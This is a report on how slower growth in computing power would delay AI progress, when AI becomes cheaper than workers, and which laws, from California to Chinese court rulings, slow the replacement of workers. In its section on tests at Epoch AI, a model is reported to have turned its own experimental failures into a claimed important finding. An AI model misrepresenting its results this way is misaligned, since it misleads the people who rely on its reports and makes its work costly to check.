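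These rates are only illustrative. Epoch AI puts recent growth in training compute at about fivefold a year, and estimates for methods vary enormously. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. On those figures, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute would take this many years:

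| Yearly improvement in methods | Compute grows 5-fold | Compute grows 2.5-fold | Compute grows 1.5-fold | Compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 50-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

If Ho's best guess is right, slowing the growth of training compute to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power are growing, would delay the gain by less than five months. If methods improve only twofold a year, the same slowdown would delay it by almost 16 months, and freezing training compute would delay it by seven years.

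### How researchers measure better methods

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, was the first large measurement of how fast methods for language models improve. They used statistics on data from hundreds of past models to separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods. They concluded that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three times more efficient each year.

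Ho now acknowledges that the approach has a serious weakness. It assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but the richest ones probably have both better methods and more compute. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on one scale, estimates about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the highest estimate. It tracks the smallest training run that has reached each level of ability and finds that the compute required falls about 60-fold a year.

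Matching existing abilities is easier than developing new ones, though, because developers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute. But someone must first train the more capable model. The 60-fold figure is therefore a better guide to how fast existing abilities become easier to reproduce than to how fast new ones would appear if the largest training runs stopped growing.

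### Would methods keep improving?

The table treats methods and compute as independent, but there is good reason to doubt this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main inventions of the past decade from a small modern language model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the inventions saved less than half the compute. Together, those tested made the model 7.9 times as compute-efficient as the older design. Adding estimates for others still left the total gain below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

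Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Around 2017, developers began to replace an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the Transformer and the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended.

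A statistical estimate can therefore show steady progress in methods when nobody has invented anything. By the same extrapolation, ever-larger Transformers would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, even if their design never changed. That gain would stop once training runs stopped growing.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the difference with two simple models. In the first, ability is A × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute, so better methods help even if T is fixed. In the second, which they offer as an extreme case, ability is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better methods then help only until A reaches T, after which progress stops until someone builds more computing power.

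The evidence for dependence on scale is not conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures assume that the same trends hold for training runs more than 10,000 times larger than theirs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had considered a similar effect in their own data and found little sign of it. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also left out post-training and data quality. Ho, writing in early 2026, suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, because models had improved considerably over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

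Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If growth stopped, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

They would still need computing power for experiments. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and experiments took most of the rest. Small experiments can't fully replace large ones, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing most discoveries as small, each worth about 1.2 times as much compute, with occasional gains of 2 or 10 times. A tenfold gain in a year from small discoveries alone would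 take about 13 of them, and more in practice, since Gundlach and colleagues found that combined improvements gave less than the product of their separate effects.

Methods would thus probably improve more slowly if compute did, and the delays in the table are better read as minimums.

### Forecasts of the delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AI progress. It assumes that progress in methods depends entirely on computing power for experiments. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

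The time horizon and the computing power used for research had both grown at steady rates, so under the researchers' assumption their growth rates must be proportional. If computing power grew 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, its growth rate would halve on a logarithmic scale, and the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Allowing for growth in the number of human researchers changes this only slightly.

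They applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which computing power keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows:

| Milestone | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, half completed | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, half completed | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% completed | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. The researchers found weak evidence that extra compute brings diminishing returns. If it does, the delays would be longer, and AI would become able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

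The model's dates are already outdated. Early in 2026, a METR researcher predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. A working month is about 170 hours, so AI may well complete half of month-long tasks before OpenAI's projected slowdown starts. Under the model, the slowdown would then delay only longer tasks and higher standards of reliability.

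The recent acceleration also counts against the model's main assumption. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, leading models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in the same year. Growth in training compute did not speed up enough to match. The change came at roughly the same time as reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so new methods can speed up progress without faster growth in compute, at least for a time.

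Suppose growth in compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, a milestone two years away would be delayed by about a year and a half. If methods kept improving tenfold a year regardless, the delay would be only about five months. The actual delay would probably be between the two.

### More work from each chip

Developers can also get more out of the hardware. Li calculates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. But most of that gain came from buying new chips and would shrink if purchases slowed. An agent has to keep a long record of its work available, so its speed depends heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, and Nvidia's newest chips are much better at both. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell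 generation supplied 73% of the capacity for running agents but only half of the raw computing power.

Epoch AI calculates that one of the latest Blackwell chips can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200, but it expects the next generation to improve on Blackwell by only a factor of 2.2, so a gain this large may not be repeated. In one check with a real model, the Blackwell chip delivered only about half the calculated speed.

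Better software speeds up training on chips that developers already own. In a recent round of standard industry tests, software tuning alone raised training speed by about 20% on AMD's chips and by 20 to 85% on Nvidia's, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Coding agents now do some of this tuning. The gains are limited because a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

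### AI that does AI research

AI might offset a slowdown by taking over the research. Better models would find better methods, which would produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human staff.

In one rough calculation, research effort and the efficiency of methods both triple each year, so an increase in research effort yields an equal proportional increase in efficiency. Data on past models suggest that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. For AI progress to sustain itself, a 6.5-point improvement must in turn raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point.

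The best available figure is lower. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. AI gave engineers no clear benefit in early 2025, and the company's models had gained 16 points since then, so the productivity gain works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

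This conclusion depends on how fast methods are improving. If they improve tenfold a year, as Ho thinks, each increase in research effort is worth about twice as much, and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's figure would then be above the threshold, while METR's would still be below it. Even so, Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he once did, because much of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs.

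AI's contribution is also growing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling about every month. In an April test of research decisions, an Anthropic model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. These figures measure use and judgment rather than finished discoveries, but they suggest the 9% will rise.

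AI systems that do research would help least during a shortage of computing power, because they run on the same scarce chips as everything else and the experiments they propose need more of them. If they think of ten times as many ideas but can test only twice as many, most of the extra ideas will go untested. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far additional research labor can make up for missing computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

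AI may also speed up some kinds of progress much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in software, mathematics and other fields where results are easy to check. The crossover in work that depends on judgment could still require more compute or better data.

Even if AI speeds up its own development too little to start a self-sustaining acceleration, it would still recover part of the progress lost to a shortage. It would be a mistake to ignore this effect, as Whitfill and colleagues' forecast deliberately does.

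### Chinese laboratories under US chip controls

China's AI developers have had restricted access to advanced chips since 2022, when the United States began requiring export licenses for the H100. Epoch AI estimates that since then 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet the best open models, many of them Chinese, are not far behind the leading closed models. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched the cybersecurity skills the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

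The controls have caused more trouble in running models than in training them. After the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it publicly admitted that the service was extremely slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Training has also suffered, with DeepSeek delaying a model that year after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports.

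Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for data centers outside the United States that provide these companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Operators that were already providing that much have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the government will decide on licenses case by case.

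Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent computing power abroad. It has released a major model about every six months, but it expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same person estimates that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027, a delay of about six months. If the longer interval persisted and each release were as large an advance as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast, and its delay would grow by six months every year.

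Moonshot and Z.AI have slowed partly because of chips and partly because American companies have become better at stopping others from distilling their models. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late before the new rule could have had much effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, expects the obstacles to distillation to have an effect sooner than the loss of computing power, because they interfere with post-training. He expects the loss of computing power to affect mainly the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

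Chinese developers have responded much as Cunningham and colleagues' point about incentives would predict. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size, and Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to changes to its architecture. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to controls later.

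A worldwide shortage of computing power would probably be harder to work around than export controls on China. Chinese companies have been able to learn from stronger models that others paid to train. If the leading developers slowed down as well, there would be fewer such models. A six-month gap under export controls is therefore weak evidence of how long the whole field would take to make the same advances with a tenth of the chips.

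## When does AI become cheaper than a worker, and what already delays the switch?

For many office tasks, computing is already a very small part of the cost of using AI, so when AI becomes cheaper than a worker depends mostly on how much checking the work needs, how much its mistakes cost and how hard it is to fit AI into a firm.

### The crossover with real prices

In the crossover condition, c + w·r + e < w·t, the term e covers every cost other than computing and the person's time. Splitting it into its two main parts gives:

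c + w·r + p·L + F/n < w·t

Here p is the extra chance, compared with a person working alone, that a serious mistake gets through, and L is the cost of that mistake, including any legal liability. F is the one-off cost of integrating the AI into the firm's systems, and n is the number of tasks that share it. As before, c is the cost of computing, w is the person's hourly cost, r is the hours spent instructing and checking the AI, and t is the hours the task takes without AI.

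*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of models from OpenAI and other companies, provides figures for most of this cost comparison. The researchers collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare the models' work with a professional's, without telling them which was which. On 220 of the tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. Checking a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86.

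One of their scenarios has the professional try the model once, check the result and redo the whole task if the result is no better than a person's. Their figures imply these average costs per task:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | A model that always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results better than the professional's | 12.5% | 39% | 100% |
| Computing | $0.07 | $0.76 | $0.76 |
| Checking | $86 | $86 | $86 |
| Redoing rejected work | $316 | $220 | $0 |
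| Total, compared with $361 for a person alone | $402 | $307 | $87 |

GPT-5 costs ten times as much to run as GPT-4o, yet only GPT-5 makes the work cheaper than having the professional do it alone, because the professional has to redo less of its output. In this scenario, a model starts to save money once it beats the professional 24% of the time. Making GPT-5 free would save only another 76 cents. As long as a person checks everything, even a perfect model can't cut the cost by more than about three-quarters.

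The scenario is unfavorable to AI in one respect, because a rejected draft may need only small repairs. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts again, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only those, the total cost would fall to about $150.

But the scenario also leaves out integration and the mistakes that checkers miss. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or up to 2% of all its drafts, as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. If checkers missed half of these, an average cost of more than about $6,000 per missed mistake would cancel the $54 saving.

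Models have since become much better at this test. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that in March 2026 experts rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than the professional's on 83% of the tasks. Redoing the other 17% would cost about $61 per task when averaged over all tasks, so checking the model's work would now be the largest cost.

### How fast the price of AI output is falling

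Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling differ mainly because researchers measure different things. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, within its overall range of 9- to 900-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller drop of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated the cost of completing a whole test, whereas Epoch AI compared prices per token. The whole-test figure is a better guide to the cost of work, because recent models often cost less per token but use many more tokens to reach an answer.

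Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as they became larger and reasoned for longer. A firm can therefore get last year's level of ability for much less, but may pay more than before if it needs the newest model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models, is already too high to justify for many tasks.

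Prices within each class of model fall even more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the price per token halves every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These figures don't account for the better models buyers get for their money each year.

For most tasks in the table, though, even a tenfold fall in the price of computing would hardly matter. It would cut GPT-5's total of $307 by 68 cents.

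### When a firm can stop checking

Better models reduce the need for checking, but less than their accuracy scores suggest. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a sensible person would spend checking a draft. In the main example, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it adds ten hours of work later. If 30% of drafts contain a mistake, the person should spend about 18 minutes checking each one. At 3%, this falls to about 6 minutes. Below 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves, so the person should stop checking.

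This delay could therefore end quite suddenly, but the firm first has to know that the error rate is low enough. In this example, it would need about 350 drafts in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident. A firm that handles thousands of similar claims or invoices could check that many in weeks, but one that writes a few unusual contracts a year might never have enough to check.

Some simple work may be close to the point where AI is cheaper than a worker. Lijo had a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write 140 short briefs from companies' published accounts and found no errors. AI can also do the checking. A second model caught every planted mistake when it looked up all nine figures in a brief. But when it was told in its instructions that the error rate was 3% and the true rate was 30%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure.

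People make the same kind of mistake. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyzes, consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who used GPT-4 after some training finished in 26 minutes, and 60% got the right answer. Those without AI took 38 minutes, and 84.5% got it right. By Lijo's calculation, GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

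*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms will skip checks on AI's work more often as AI takes on longer tasks, because automation keeps getting cheaper while experts who can check it remain scarce. If so, some firms will replace workers before AI is the cheaper option and find out only later. A law requiring human review would prevent this, but it would also keep people checking after the checks had stopped being worthwhile.

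### Delays that need no new law

AI's reliability has improved more slowly than its ability. Tawil reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, found only modest gains in reliability over nearly two years of rapid progress up to late 2025. By their definition, a reliable system behaves consistently when it repeats a task, copes with small changes and fails in predictable ways. A model that is right 99% of the time may still need a person to check everything, because nobody knows in advance which 1% will be wrong. This is partly why reliable self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

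Integration is expensive for small firms because they have few tasks to spread the cost over. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A computer vision system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. The researchers estimated that only 23% of US pay for visual tasks went to tasks worth automating. If suppliers sold one system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the share could reach 88%.

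These estimates are probably too pessimistic for today's models. They assume each firm has to train a system for its own task, whereas a general-purpose model can often examine a photograph without extra training. The bakery would still need cameras, a connection to its ordering system and somebody to deal with rejected flour. In larger firms, the AI also has to work with old software and data scattered across many systems, and managers have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

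A lot of useful knowledge is also missing from the instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or talking to other people. When they shortened the instructions by more than half, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. A new employee would ask colleagues and remember the answers. Tawil cites the commentator Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models' inability to learn continuously in this way is a critical bottleneck.

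Finally, some customers and colleagues want to deal with a person. Patients may prefer a human therapist, and a manager reading a financial forecast may want to question the analyst who made it. Better models and cheaper integration should gradually shrink the other delays, but they may do little to change this preference.

### Tests on real work in 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). Progress has been very fast, but the best model still failed on more than four-fifths of the projects.

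Epoch AI tried models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A checker would have to understand the experiment to notice the error, so checking such work takes an expert's time.

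The researchers had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard expected of employees. This is a small test at one unusual employer, but it suggests that AI may save little while an expert still has to fix its work, then take over a task completely once it is good enough.

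Even much higher scores on *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could do a whole job. In most jobs, somebody has to decide what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in these two benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained.

### Decades or a few years?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case for slow change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they allow that AI could have enormous effects, but they expect those effects to take decades. They distinguish the invention of a new model from innovation, which turns it into a useful product, and diffusion, which is the product's spread into wide use. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell gives the example of legal research. A new language model is an invention,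 a research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens only when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

Most of AI's rapid progress has been in invention, which doesn't necessarily speed up the work of putting inventions to use. People who expect slow adoption often point to electricity, because factories took more than 40 years to change their layout to make full use of it. They also note that demand for radiologists has grown despite AI that reads scans, and that many trials of AI at drive-through restaurants have failed.

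Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The economist Anton Korinek thinks the economy could stop needing human labor if developers achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. They and others who expect rapid change argue that AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies and affects many occupations at once, so displaced workers will have fewer other jobs to move to. They can cite rising scores on *GDPval* and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic who say AI now does almost all of their coding. Amodei's company sells the technology, so his forecast warrants caution, but the test results don't depend on it.

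New firms could also avoid much of the delay from reorganization, because they can build their work around AI from the start. Tawil cites an experiment in which researchers from INSEAD and Harvard Business School trained randomly chosen startups to use AI. These startups later earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. If such firms take customers from older competitors, AI can spread before the older firms change. But the experiment measured revenue at very young companies, so it is weak evidence of how quickly they could displace a bank or a hospital.

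The two sides disagree most fundamentally about whether better AI will remove the obstacles to its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent might connect a firm's software, read its old files and ask employees how things work. If so, integration would become cheaper as models improved, and the slow adoption of electricity would be a poor guide. The 2026 tests suggest that agents cannot yet do this reliably, since they struggle most with open-ended work. But after a sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index in eight months, they may not need decades. On this evidence, the crossover could come within a few years for well-defined computer work and considerably later for whole jobs that depend on context or trust.

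### What the employment data show

The most discussed evidence comes from a November 2025 Stanford study that used payroll records from ADP to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Tawil reports that the study found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Older workers and people in less exposed occupations saw no such decline. This is what we would expect if AI does the simple, well-specified work that firms usually give to beginners.

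The researchers allowed for changes that affect a whole firm, so general trouble at particular employers is unlikely to explain the result. Other economists still dispute that AI was the cause. Software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Both could have reduced hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI, and firms that cut back on hiring tend to hire fewer beginners first.

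Job losses in customer service would be a poor test of whether change will be fast or slow. Tawil notes that even many people who expect slow change think the number of customer service representatives will fall significantly within 15 years, because ordinary technologies have also eliminated jobs, such as typist and elevator operator.

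## Which rules on the use of AI could slow the replacement of workers?

Most of the existing delays should shrink as AI improves, but a legal requirement stays in force until somebody changes it, so it could keep people in jobs that AI already does well. How strongly a rule protects those jobs depends on which cost it raises in the crossover condition:

c + w·r + p·L + F/n < w·t

A human-review requirement raises r, the hours spent instructing and checking the AI. Liability raises L, the cost of a serious mistake. Severance pay is a one-off cost, like the integration cost, F. If AI is banned from a role, the cost comparison no longer matters.

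| Kind of rule | Example | In force | Effect on the cost of replacing a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in a role | California: public school staff must be people | From January 2027 | Rules out AI at any price |
| Professional license | Illinois: only licensed people may provide therapy | Since August 2025 | Rules out AI working alone |
| Human review | California: lawyers must verify AI's work | From January 2027 | Adds checking time |
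| Liability | EU Product Liability Directive | From December 9, 2026 | Makes mistakes more expensive |
| Limit on dismissal | China's Labor Contract Law | Since 2008 | Adds a one-off payment for each current employee |
| Notice and disclosure | California: notice of automation layoffs | From January 2027 | Adds paperwork and publicity |
| Union contract | Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts | Until September 2030 | Keeps people on the payroll |

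### Jobs that only a person may hold

California has gone furthest in requiring human teachers. Assembly Bill 2148, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on June 30, 2026, requires staff and contractors in public schools to be "natural people", according to EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students*. In August he signed a law requiring every faculty member and every course's instructor of record at California State University to be a human being, according to the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes, who wrote the law. Laws from 2024 and 2025 already required human instructors at community colleges, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

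These laws have probably not saved many jobs yet. When the university bill was before the legislature, there were few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI, although it had a $17 million contract with OpenAI (KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026)). The laws also protect positions more than the amount of work people do. For example, a course must have a human instructor, but that requirement alone doesn't limit how many students the instructor can teach with AI's help.

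Professional licenses can have much the same effect as a ban. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling and notes, but AI may not conduct therapy conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law led the maker of Ash, a therapy app, to stop serving people in Illinois. Human therapists may not have gained clients as a result, because people there can still discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot.

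A state can also relax its licensing rules once it trusts a system. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. This resembles Lijo's calculation that a firm would need about 350 faultless drafts before it could safely stop checking.

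Requiring a human operator in driverless vehicles removes most of the saving, because the technology is supposed to save the driver's wage. In the formula, r becomes as large as t. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard any driverless vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. Companies can also start in places with looser rules, as Aurora did when it launched driverless trucks in Texas in 2025.

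### Work that a person must check

On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed three laws on AI at work, one of which covers lawyers. Under the signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers may use generative AI to assist them but may not delegate "the practice of law" to it, and the section doesn't define that phrase. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* makes the law sound stricter by describing it as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs. Lawyers who use AI must take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct any errors, and must tell the court about any use of AI in documents submitted to it. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must also personally verify every citation in it. Arbitrators face a tighter rule and may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

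A lawyer can therefore still have AI draft a brief, as long as the lawyer checks it properly. If legal work resembles the tasks in *GDPval* and the drafts are good, a firm that checks everything needs only about 27% as many hours as before. The law protects the job of the lawyer who signs the brief, but not that of the junior colleague who would have written the first draft. Cheaper legal services might bring in enough new work to keep both busy, but the law doesn't ensure that.

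California has a comparable rule in medicine. Since January 2025, the Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from using AI alone to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician has to make the decision. The act protects patients from bad refusals, but it preserves only the clinician's work needed to review a case.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader oversight requirement for AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, performance management and task allocation, as Fisher Phillips' *Chinese Court Rules Employer Can’t Fire Worker Because AI Took His Job* notes. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand and override them, and the organizations using them must assign trained people to oversee them. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December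 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

For most systems, the act does not require a person to approve each result, so one overseer could supervise a great deal of work. The act also classifies systems by the danger they pose to the people they affect, not by the number of jobs they replace. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk, whereas one that does the work of a marketing department may not be.

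### Who pays for mistakes

Liability rules let a firm decide how much checking of an AI's work is worthwhile. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A firm that replaces an employee with an agent therefore can't escape a claim by blaming the agent.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. The directive does not cover ordinary business losses, so it matters more for a medical system than for one that writes sales reports.

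Liability slows the replacement of workers most where mistakes are expensive and AI still makes many of them. As AI becomes more reliable, the expected cost of its mistakes, p·L, falls, but a human-review requirement still adds the same hours of work.

### Dismissal cases in China

In 2025 and 2026, courts and arbitration panels in several Chinese cities ruled for workers whose employers had dismissed them after AI took over their jobs. The rulings depended mainly on whether adopting AI counts as a "major change in objective circumstances" under Article 40 of the Labor Contract Law. If such a change makes a contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on a new one, the employer may dismiss the worker with severance pay and either 30 days' notice or an extra month's salary. A worker dismissed unlawfully can claim double the statutory severance.

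The Beijing case concerned a Mr. Liu, who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His company switched to automated collection in early 2024, closed his department and dismissed him that December. An arbitration panel and two courts found the dismissal unlawful. The appeal court reasoned that any company should foresee technological development as a risk of its normal operations, according to L&E Global's *China* (2026). Under Beijing's guidance, a major change must be unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, such as a shutdown forced by a change in the law. The company also failed to prove that it had tried to agree on a new contract with Liu, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

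Stephen G. reports in *China on AI Job Loss* that the company had to pay 791,815 yuan ($113,956). This was double the statutory severance, so the unlawful dismissal cost the company about 396,000 yuan more than severance alone.

Zhou, a quality assurance supervisor in Hangzhou, earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models until AI took over the work. The company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan, and when he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. According to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, the court found that the company had not shown that it had undergone a major change, such as a merger or relocation, or that the contract had become impossible to perform. The court also found the pay cut unreasonable and upheld Zhou's claim to more compensation.

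In the Guangzhou case, a graphic designer named Wei received 41,000 yuan in severance after more than three years at a tech company, and the courts ordered the company to pay another 35,000 yuan (Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*). The judge held that employers should offer affected workers other positions or training before ending their contracts.

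The Hangzhou court stated more broadly that companies cannot unilaterally lay off employees or cut their pay because of technological progress, according to Swezey's *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026). Employers still have several lawful options. A worker can agree to leave in return for a payment. Article 41 also permits larger layoffs because of major technological innovation, but the employer must follow stricter procedures. It must notify the employees or their union, report to the labor authorities and keep workers whom the law protects, according to Legal60's *AI-Driven Structural Layoffs in China*. A company that automates a whole department may therefore have a clearer legal basis for layoffs than one that replaces a single person.

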